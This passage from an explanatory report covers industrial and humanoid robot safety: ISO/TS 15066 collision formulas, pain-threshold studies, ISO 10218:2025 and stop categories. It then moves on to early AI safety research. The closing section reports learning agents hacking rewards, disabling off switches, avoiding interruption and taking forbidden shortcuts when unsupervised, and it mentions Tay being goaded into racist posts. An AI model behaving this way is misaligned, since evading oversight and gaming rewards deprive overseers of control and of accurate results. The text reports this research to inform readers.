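ISO/TS 15066 works out how slowly by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot's weight that takes part in the collision (mR), the other is the body part (mH), and the spring is the flesh, with stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. The robot arrives at speed v and pushes the body part along until both move at the same speed. At that moment the flesh is at its most compressed and the force is at its highest. The energy that has gone into the flesh by then is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass":

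μ = (mR × mH) ÷ (mR + mH)

A spring pressed with force F holds energy F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives the fastest the robot may move without exceeding the permitted force Fmax:

vmax = Fmax ÷ √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's constants for hands and fingers, which are a permitted force of 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms), a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. For contact lasting less than half a second, ISO permits at least double the force, or 280 newtons.

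Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, applied the formula to the UR10e, a common cobot whose moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms. ISO lets engineers estimate mR as half the moving weight plus the load, which makes 15 kilograms for an empty arm. If the hand is free to move away, μ is about 0.58 kilograms and the speed limit is:

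280 ÷ √(0.577 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 meters per second

If the hand is lying against a table, it can't move away. Svarny and colleagues treat it as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's 15 kilograms. The speed limit falls to 0.26 meters per second for the first half second of contact, and to 0.13 if the robot might keep pressing, because the permitted force is then only 140 newtons. So the same robot may move ten times as fast near a free hand as near one it could trap. Planners seldom know where a worker's hand will be, and if it could end up between the arm and the table, they have to use the lower limit.

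The difference is so large because of where the energy goes. At 1.35 meters per second the UR10e carries about 13.6 joules, but the flesh of a free hand absorbs only half a joule, and the rest remains as motion of the arm and hand. A hand against a table can't move with the arm, so its flesh absorbs nearly all the energy. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, criticize ISO for accounting for trapping only by lowering the force limit, without changing the mass of the body part. For the hand, ISO's method would give 0.67 meters per second, five times the speed calculated for a hand that can't move.

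The formula also depends on an estimate of the robot's mass, which can be wrong. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", because the rule of using half the moving weight often overestimates the mass. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots and found that in some cases a robot could move at up to four times ISO's speed and still stay within the force limits. But the mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and Zanella and colleagues warn that in some postures it is greater than the rule suggests, which would make the permitted speed too high. Bricher and Müller measured collisions for a screwing task with a KUKA iiwa cobot and settled on 0.10 meters per second near hands, whereas Svarny and colleagues had calculated 0.16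 for a robot of that type. It is therefore safest to measure the forces at the actual workplace, as Svarny and colleagues recommend.

Designers can raise the speed limit by making the arm lighter or softer. In tests by Svarny and colleagues, a padded skin reduced the force of a collision with a free body part by about 40%. A larger contact area also helps by spreading the force. If the limit is on pressure, doubling the area doubles the permitted force and so the permitted speed. A narrow tool concentrates the force, so a cobot that is safe with an empty gripper may not be safe when holding a screwdriver. Partly for this reason, ISO's 2025 revision of its main robot standard, ISO 10218, treats only a whole application as collaborative, not the robot by itself.

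These safeguards make robots slower. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* (Gingras, St-Jean and Plante, 2025) compares a small conventional robot whose tip can reach 11 meters per second with a cobot that typically moves at 1 meter per second, and even slower in its full collaborative mode. Most force-limited robots move slowly even when nobody is near, because they are set up as if contact were always possible. Some researchers therefore combine the two methods, so that the robot moves fast while people are far away and slows to a force-limited speed when they come close.

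### How much force can a person take?

The force limits are based on experiments on volunteers and on older literature. Under ISO's criterion, accidental contact may reach the point where pressure starts to hurt, but it may not cause even a slight injury.

In the main experiment behind the 2016 document, researchers at the University of Mainz in Germany tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They used an algometer, a device that presses on the skin with slowly increasing force until the person signals that it has begun to hurt. The part that touched the skin was a metal block 14 millimeters square with rounded edges.

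This gave ISO pressure limits only for cases where a fairly narrow part of a robot traps someone. ISO estimated the limits for broad surfaces and sudden blows from published data that nobody had verified for this purpose. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that most of the limits counted as preliminary for this reason. ISO noted that it expected the values "to evolve in future editions". Britain's safety regulator, HSE, had funded a study of the evidence for the limits, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, while the ISO document was still a draft.

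Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the estimates with measurements. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. They left out one point, the neck muscle, because the doctors on the team thought a blow so close to important nerves was too risky.

For trapping, the researchers used an algometer like the one in Mainz. The volunteer held a switch while an operator turned a crank that pushed the contact piece forward at one millimeter per second. When it began to hurt, the volunteer pressed the switch fully and the piece sprang back. For blows, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, about the range of a cobot's effective mass. They let it swing into the body part, caught it, and released it again 0.05 meters per second faster, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold had to lie between the last two blows, so they took the midpoint. Volunteers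 wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before each blow.

The tests produced about 29,000 observations and no injuries. This table compares some of the limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed for broad surfaces with ISO's limits for trapping, all in newtons:

| Body part | ISO/TS 15066, trapping | Behrens and colleagues, trapping | Behrens and colleagues, blow |
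|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 150 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 200 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 |

By this measure, ISO's estimates were close or slightly strict for the hand and shin, but much too high for the trunk and thigh. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so a robot that might trap someone's abdomen would have to move 45% more slowly under the new limit. ISO's rule of doubling the permitted force for short contacts also looks a little generous for broad surfaces, where the limits for blows averaged 1.8 times those for trapping.

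When ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, it carried over the 2016 limits unchanged instead of adopting these numbers, according to Zanella and colleagues.

### What the researchers disagree about

Contact can hurt even within a limit based on the onset of pain. Behrens and colleagues set theirs at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, to match ISO's pressure limits, so three quarters of people would already feel at least slight pain at the limit. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain also began below ISO's limits. People reached the most pain they could bear above those limits, and going that far caused minor bruising in very few of them.

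Behrens and colleagues ask whether limits based on pain are too strict. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling start at about three times the force at which pain starts, so a limit based on injury would let robots move much faster. Pain is also subjective and varies with a person's emotional state.

But pain is much easier to study than injury. A researcher can stop a test when a volunteer says that it hurts, whereas finding the threshold for injury means injuring someone. Most data on injuries come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and Zanella and colleagues note that researchers can learn little about mild harm from such data. A pain limit leaves a margin below injury, which seems worth keeping while researchers know so little about where minor injuries begin. However, the limit slows production, and a factory that finds its cobot too slow may be tempted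 to go without it.

Behrens and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the sexes in 45 of 96 comparisons, and men's thresholds were usually higher where the model included the difference. They calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70% male. At the breastbone, the limit for trapping is 80 newtons, but the same model gives about 97 newtons for a group of men and 51 for a group of women. Their published coefficients imply that about 93% of women and 61% of men would feel pain at 80 newtons. A mostly female workforce would need a lower limit to get the same protection.

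ISO doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but tools and parts often have edges. Han and colleagues struck 37 young men with a wedge and a rounded cylinder, and the sharper shape usually hurt at a lower force. They doubt that a single force limit for each body part can cover robots of different shapes. Pressure would be a better measure, but their pressure sensor couldn't cover the whole contact surface and was probably too slow for such short blows, so they discarded its data.

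Even the pressure limits from Mainz are in doubt. Behrens and colleagues repeated that experiment with 11 people and the same kind of metal block, and the Mainz thresholds were almost three times as high as theirs on average. For the abdomen, the Mainz threshold was 335 newtons per square centimeter and theirs was 49. Eleven people is a small group, but an earlier repetition with 90 men produced results much closer to theirs. The Mainz figures for the abdomen are also inconsistent with each other, because the force reported for the same point was only 36 newtons. If the Mainz pressures are too high, a robot that keeps to them could press harder than ISO intended.

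### Measuring the distance with learned vision

Body parts differ so much in how much force they can withstand that a robot could save time by responding to whichever part is nearest. A laser scanner can't tell a hand from a head. Bricher and Müller tested whether deep learning, in which a program learns to recognize things from many labeled examples, could tell body parts apart using a camera that also measures depth.

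One study compared four methods of locating a person near a robot. The first drew a box around the person, the second traced the person's outline, the third located the joints, and the fourth outlined each body part separately. The robot moved at up to 1.6 meters per second while the person was far away. When the person came too close, it slowed to a speed that kept the force of a collision within ISO's limits. That speed ranged from 0.05 meters per second for the head to 0.20 for the thighs.

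The longer a system takes to recognize a person, the more distance the separation formula requires. Locating the joints was the fastest method, with a delay of up to 0.305 seconds from the camera image to the slower robot. Outlining each body part took up to 0.812 seconds, during which a person can walk 1.3 meters, but it had the smallest depth error, about 15 centimeters, compared with 21 for the joints and 40 for the simple box.

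In the test, a robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby. The task took an average of 22.8 seconds with the body-part method, 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner, and 35.1 seconds at a constant low speed with no monitoring. The method that located joints was as fast as the body-part method on average, but its times varied more because the system slowed the robot when it lost track of body parts hidden from the camera.

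The time saved is modest, and it comes from one person doing one task, with ten runs per method. Bricher and Müller describe the system as a feasibility study that nobody has certified for use. In their accuracy tests, the software didn't detect the person at all in some poses, which is a more serious problem than delay. A larger Zd can compensate for a position error of 15 centimeters, but no term in the formula compensates for failing to detect someone.

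## What makes a robot's safety function reliable?

The formulas for distance and force assume that the robot will stop or slow down when it should. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with this assumption. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe it as preventing harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. A switch wearing out is a random failure, while a programming mistake is systematic because it gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise.

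Engineers guard against both by separating the safety function from the program that controls the robot's work. A safety function is any function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens. The work program may be long, and it changes whenever the factory changes its product. The safety function does very little, seldom changes, and runs on its own circuits or controller.

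A programmer can tell a robot to move slowly near people, but OSHA doesn't count this command as protection by itself. If safety depends on the speed, a separate safety function has to monitor it. The robot will then stop before it goes too fast, even if the work program contains a mistake. Engineers have to show that the monitor works, but they don't have to prove that the whole program is correct, which would be very hard.

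### Rating a stop circuit

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning that it doesn't work when somebody needs it. Faults that only stop the robot unnecessarily don't count toward this limit.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | On average, one per |
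|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

Taczała (2025), *Changes to ISO 10218*, gives level d with a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour as an example of what ISO's newest robot standard requires. This limit is about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation. For a company with 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, it would allow almost three such failures a year for each safety function. A failure hurts someone only if they rely on the function before anybody notices the fault.

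Engineers calculate a rate this low from data on the individual parts and the way the circuit connects them. They can't establish it by watching a robot, because being 95% confident of it would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure.

The circuit that stops a robot when a gate opens is an example of a reliable safety function. The gate switch has two sets of contacts, each with its own wire to the safety controller. The controller operates two contactors, which are heavy switches, placed one after the other on the cable that feeds the robot's motors. Opening the gate opens both contactors. Either one can cut the power alone, so if the contacts of one weld together, the other still stops the robot. A broken wire also stops the robot.

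This duplication is called redundancy, and it works much better with fault detection. After each stop, the controller checks that both contactors opened and blocks the restart if one didn't. Without this check, the robot would keep working normally with one contactor welded shut, and nobody would know that only the other could still stop it.

Suppose that each contactor has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of welding shut. Over ten years of continuous operation, the chance that both do so is about 0.7%, or 1 in 140:

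(1 − e^(−0.0876))² ≈ 0.007

If the controller checks them every day and somebody replaces a faulty one at once, both would have to fail within the same 24 hours. Over ten years, the chance of this is about 1 in 480,000:

3,650 × (24 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 0.000002

The daily check matters because a welded contactor can go unnoticed for a year if nobody opens the gate in that time. Gates that people rarely use therefore need regular tests.

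The calculation also assumes that the two contactors fail independently. If 2% of failures came from something that hits both at once, such as a power surge or a bad batch of parts, the chance of both failing within ten years would be about 1 in 570, however often the controller checked them. Engineers therefore also have to guard against shared causes, for instance by running the two sets of wires along different routes. The failure rate doesn't cover programming mistakes either, and two identical controllers would share any mistake. The standards address these mistakes by regulating how people write, review and test the safety software.

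### Design first, warnings last

A reliable stop circuit isn't the first choice, because it's better to have no hazard to stop. Robot standards set out three steps, and designers move on to the next only when they have done what they can with the one before:

1. Design the hazard out, for example by using a weaker motor or moving a post away from the arm.
2. Put a safeguard, such as a fence or a light curtain, between people and the hazards that remain.
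3. Warn and train people about whatever risk is left.

At the die-casting plant where the robot pinned an operator against a steel pole and killed him in 1984, the first step would have been to remove the pole, and the second would have been to install a fence without gaps. The company had relied mostly on the third step.

Instructions come last because they work only if everybody follows them every time. According to OSHA, the most common human error is that workers become too familiar with a robot and put themselves in a dangerous position while programming or repairing it. They also rush, because they or their employers want production to start again. Even a careful worker may tell a robot to move left and see it move right, because the robot hangs from the ceiling and its left is the worker's right.

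Rare lapses add up when a task is frequent. At the 1980s welding plant, operators cleaned the welding tip about 30 times a day, or 7,200 times in a year of 240 working days. An operator who skipped the safe procedure once in a thousand times would be unprotected about seven times a year.

OSHA doesn't treat the order as absolute. For instance, gloves can be the best protection against a hot part. But if the initial risk is medium or higher, warnings and emergency stops can't be the main protection.

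### Assessing one task

A team that includes people who know the work carries out a risk assessment to decide which safeguards a robot needs. Suppose a robot loads a press, and parts jam in its gripper several times a shift, so a worker has to pull them out.

The team first records what the robot is for, how far it can reach and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists every task anyone does near the robot, including unrelated tasks such as OSHA's example of replacing a lamp above it, and the hazards of each. While clearing a jam, for example, the worker could be crushed against the press, cut by a sharp part or burned by a hot one.

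For each hazard, the team estimates the severity of the injury, the worker's exposure, and the chance of avoiding harm. The simplest method, in ISO 13849-1, gives each factor one of two ratings. Being crushed is a serious injury, and several jams a shift is frequent exposure. The safety function that protects the worker therefore needs performance level e if the arm moves too fast to dodge, or level d if it is slow enough. A hazard that is rarely encountered, easy to avoid, and would cause only a slight injury would need level a.

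The team then goes through the three steps. A different gripper might jam less often, or the worker might be able to clear it from outside the fence. If someone still has to go in, an interlocked gate can stop the arm. The team compares the level the gate's circuit achieves with the level the task requires. If the circuit reaches only c and the task requires d, the team has to improve the circuit or reduce the risk another way, then compare the levels again.

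Much of a risk assessment is judgment, and two teams could reasonably disagree about whether a worker could dodge an arm. Each member therefore reviews the ratings separately before the team meets to settle disagreements. An assessment applies to only one installation. Two identical robots need separate assessments because one may stand next to a wall that somebody could be crushed against.

OSHA warns that a written assessment, trust in the installer, or a visual inspection isn't enough to show that an installation is safe. Before the first start-up, the installer has to test the robot on site, with the factory's own power supply and neighboring machines, and the employer has to verify the results. The checks include opening gates, blocking sensors, measuring the force of any permitted contact, and reading the safety settings off the robot's display, because an inspector can't see settings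 such as speed limits by looking at the arm.

The tests continue after that, because an installation can become unsafe without anyone deciding to change it. If worn brakes increase the stopping time in the earlier distance example from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the safe distance grows from 1.20 to 1.41 meters, and a scanner set for the old distance will stop the robot too late. Inspectors can also check quickly for altered safety settings by comparing checksums, which are short numbers calculated from all the settings.

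### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO published a new edition of its main robot standard in February 2025, the first since 2011. The work took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, led the 160 experts who worked on it. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she writes that the biggest change in approach is that the standard now states requirements careful readers previously had to infer. The part on robots themselves now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

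Some of this only records what manufacturers were already doing. For example, the standard now has a requirement about a robot's lifting capability, though Nelson Shea knew of no case where its absence had caused trouble. But Nelson Shea also wrote that every manufacturer had gaps to fill, and expected ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027.

The part on installations sorts safety functions into three groups. Taczała, who manages robot products at Mitsubishi Electric, gives an example of each. An emergency stop is always required. Slowing down where the robot might come close to somebody is optional. Monitored standstill, which checks that a stopped arm stays stopped, is required only in certain situations, such as when a worker loads parts by hand.

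The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a mass of at most 10 kilograms, can press with at most 50 newtons and can move at most 250 millimeters per second. Any other robot is Class II. The limits are low enough that the UR10e cobot is too heavy for Class I. The speed limit matches the old limit for programming a robot by hand. The new edition also includes a test for measuring the force of Class I robots, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

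A Class I robot can have simpler safeguards, but only if the job is also low-risk. The class describes only the machine, and even a light, slow arm can injure someone if it is holding a needle. Taczała suggests handling test tubes and assembling electronics as suitable work.

**Whole applications.** The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It defines a collaborative task, in which the robot and a person are in the same safeguarded area, and a collaborative application, which includes at least one such task. An application consists of the arm, its tool, its program and the parts it handles. ISO (2025) treats the robot by itself as "partly completed machinery", so an owner who changes the robot's tool has to repeat the risk assessment.

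The old edition had no cybersecurity requirements. Companies now have to assess whether an attacker could cause danger through the robot's network connections and, if so, protect the robot. Taczała lists measures such as closing unused connections, replacing default passwords, encrypting communications and requiring a login to change safety settings. Redundancy doesn't help against such an attack, because if somebody raises the speed limit over the network, both channels will enforce the wrong limit.

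### Three ways to stop

Engineers call the condition that a machine goes into when something is wrong its safe state. For a robot arm this is usually standstill, and electrical standards for machinery distinguish three ways of getting there. (These stop categories are unrelated to the categories that ISO 13849-1 uses for circuit designs.)

- A Category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. On most arms, springs then apply the brakes, which need power to stay off.
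- A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors slow the arm down under control, and then cuts it.
- A Category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts and works even if the robot's computer has failed. But the arm may leave its path as it stops, and sudden braking strains the machinery. Category 1 is gentler but relies on the motors and their controls for a moment longer. Category 2 relies on them for as long as the robot stands still, so a safety function has to monitor the robot for movement. OSHA describes this as the method used in the safety-rated monitored stop, in which a robot waits while somebody is in the shared area. The robot can resume work sooner, and its switches wear out more slowly. Any movement during the wait triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop.

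If everything else fails, engineers can cut the power. A fixed arm with working brakes then stays roughly where it is. It may still hold somebody it has trapped, but it won't start a new movement.

### Robots that fall without power

A walking robot has no such fallback. It stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, so it falls if it loses power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall of a 150-pound humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever made the stop necessary. If the robot's center of mass drops 80 centimeters, the fall releases about 530 joules, compared with the 13.6 joules the UR10e carried at the highest speed that ISO's formula allowed near a free hand. Not all of the fall's energy would go into a person, but a robot 1.7 meters tall could hit anyone within about that distance, in any direction.

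Digit, a two-legged warehouse and factory robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a Category 1 stop for this reason. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the functions of Digit's safety controller meet performance level d.

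When somebody presses the emergency stop, a legged robot still needs its battery, leg motors and balancing software to stop safely. If one of them has failed, the robot may fall. The balancing software is therefore part of both the robot's normal operation and its safety function, and engineers can't separate the two as cleanly as they can on a fixed arm.

Until recently, companies dealt with this by keeping people away, and earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When its sensors detect somebody nearby, the robot can move out of the way, stand still or sit down. Sitting is a new kind of safe state. A seated robot is low and well supported, so it presumably has much less far to fall.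 Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026).

Unlike a gate interlock, Digit 5 has to detect the person and then choose a suitable response, and it uses AI for this. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, acknowledges in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that AI can hallucinate and says the company can't "allow a humanoid this big and heavy to act upon a wrong answer". According to NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs the detection system, Agility plans to have the safety software and its AI components checked against functional safety standards, including ISO 13849, and then certified by an outside body.

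Experience can't settle the matter yet. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate was below about 1 in 22,000 hours. That bound is about 100 times the limit Taczała gives for robot safety functions. Most of those hours also came from models that worked behind barriers. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

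No finished standard deals with the problem. ISO 10218 can apply to a humanoid's arms, but it excludes hazards from moving around. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation by Prather, a director of the standards body ASTM International, ranks stability as the top safety concern for humanoids. It calls for agreed ways to measure stability and rules for how a robot should behave when it starts to lose its balance.

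ISO is working on a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, which Agility helped to start. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage when committee members comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not appear until 2028.

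The draft applies only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't cover humanoids in homes or shops. It also covers only the walking robot itself. ISO plans a second part on fitting such robots into a particular workplace, but until that exists, companies will have no standard for the job the robot does, which ISO 10218 now emphasizes most.

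## Why did safety work on AI turn from actions to text?

In the mid-2010s, many AI safety researchers wrote about robots, mostly imaginary ones. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI* that such robots feature in many seminal papers on safe AI design. The safety researchers mostly had reinforcement learning in mind, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points, called "reward", as it can. An agent has to act to earn reward, so the safety problems were about actions.

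### The cleaning robot

The best-known of these robots cleans an office. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it to illustrate five ways that a learning machine could cause an accident:

- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a side effect).
- It earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It throws out somebody's phone along with the candy wrappers, because nobody has time to check all its decisions (a failure of oversight).
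- It pokes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The paper was a research agenda and reported no measurements, but it discussed possible solutions and described problems with many of them. If the designer protects the vase by taking away points whenever the room changes, the robot will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Penalizing the robot for having influence is no easier. One standard measure of influence gives a button that cuts off power to a million homes a score of only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

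Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason for worrying about machines that act. Systems that only give people recommendations, "such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct. By this reasoning, researchers should have worried less about text than about actions.

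### The off switch and other small games

The emergency stop on a factory robot works the same way however often somebody presses it. An agent that learns from reward, however, might learn to avoid or disable the button because being stopped loses it points. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to prevent this. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 points on average (ignoring the time it takes), and the robot learns the unwanted behavior of staying indoors.

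The proposed solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choice, so that its estimate of each action's value can stay the same. This works with some learning methods but not others. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the robot actually took next, even if that was a forced shutdown, so the trip's estimated value is still 0.5. Q-learning uses the best action available next, which is carrying the box, so the estimated value is 1 and the robot keeps going out.

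Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They proved this for long-run behavior in a finite environment where the agent keeps trying every action, assuming that the designers chose the right rewards.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight problems of this kind into small computer games on grids of at most ten by ten squares. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures what the designers really want. In one game, a box is in the way of a goal, and the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct route earns 45 points but has a hidden score of only 35, because it pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved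 back from. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable and scores 43 on both.

Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, and both ignored what happened to the box. In a game where a supervisor was present half the time, both took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In a third game, A2C learned to press a button that disabled its off switch. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, learned not to press the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, but only after a small change to the code. Both programs also learned to cross an island without touching the water, but only after falling in more than 100 times.

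Leike and colleagues expected most of these failures, because neither program had a mechanism for handling them. The games showed that an agent can do very well on the score it is given while doing badly on the hidden score that matters. But each hidden score fitted only its own game, and how to write one for the world in general was an open question.

### Reward under a cost limit

OpenAI came closer to engineering practice in November 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which a robot has to reach places, press buttons or push a box without hitting things. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it keeps the reward for the task separate from the cost of unsafe events. The agent's problem is to:

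maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Every step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a vase, adds 1 to the cost. In the experiments, the limit *d* was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the advantage with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine in advance and make it too small, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. With a cost limit, they choose the collision rate they will accept, and the training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The agent then maximizes:

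reward − λ × (cost − d)

Here λ is the fine, which goes up while the cost is over the limit. Ray and colleagues compared two ordinary learning methods, PPO and TRPO, with versions that had an adjustable fine, and with a third method, CPO, that calculates the penalty afresh at each update. The table shows averages over 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
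|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with adjustable fine | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The adjustable penalty kept the robots close to the limit, but they lost at least two thirds of their reward. A four-legged robot lost almost all of it.

Some researchers doubted that limits would help with the deeper problem, since a designer can get the cost wrong just as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues replied that a rule such as not hitting people is the same whatever the robot is building, so it should carry over between tasks. They based the separation of task and safety partly on established safety engineering, and it resembles the separate safety function of an industrial robot, but the limit only influenced what the agent learned. No independent device stopped the robot at its 26th collision, and the agents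 had to keep having accidents to learn from them.

### Why little of this reached products

The papers suggest some reasons, though combining them into an explanation is an inference. The most important reason is probably that few companies sold anything the methods applied to. Ray and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning was not yet ready to be an "off-the-shelf" solution, and that most of its successes had come in simulators, where mistakes have no real consequences. The methods also required substantial resources, as the table shows.

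Older safeguards were available for machines that did move among people. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a factory arm that learns by flailing about, and said that a barrier, or a shutdown whenever somebody comes close, would keep people safe. OpenAI wanted new methods for more general systems, where such measures wouldn't always be possible, but hardly anyone was using such systems yet.

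The games became useful again once language models got tools. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them to test these models, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* adds versions set in ordinary office and software work, such as moving a database.

OpenAI's Twitter announcement of Safety Gym, reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, gave two examples of safety requirements: "not driving off a cliff, not writing abusive content". Work on abusive content had begun separately, in website comment sections.

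### From comment sections to language models

Websites have long had to decide which comments to remove. By 2017 there were too many for people to read, and governments were losing patience. That year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free service that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the *New York Times* used it.

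Perspective is a moderation classifier. To build one, a company collects many comments and pays people to label them. A program then learns which patterns of words go with which labels, and gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Suppose somebody writes "Only an idiot would believe this" under a news story and the classifier gives it 0.85. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would hide the comment or send it to a moderator. If another reader quotes the sentence to object to it, the quotation may well get a high score too, because Perspective scores the text without the conversation around it.

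The score is easy to misread. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted it to a set of comments of which half were toxic. In such a set, a score of 0.7 means about a 70% chance that the comment is toxic. But if only 2% of a site's comments are toxic, and they otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, the chance is under 5%:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.048, or a probability of about 4.5%

Meanwhile, programs that produced text were starting to embarrass their makers. In March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it down within a day and apologized.

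In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text fairly convincingly. The company held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the largest that November, the same month it released Safety Gym.

A year later, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) combined the two lines of work in *RealToxicityPrompts* by using Perspective to test language models. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had five models each continue the first half, the prompt, 25 times. They counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective gave it a score of at least 0.5. For half of the harmless prompts, GPT-3 still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

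"At least once in 25" makes the problem look more frequent than it would to someone reading a single reply. If every prompt were equally risky, it would mean that about 2.7% of continuations were toxic:

1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 0.027

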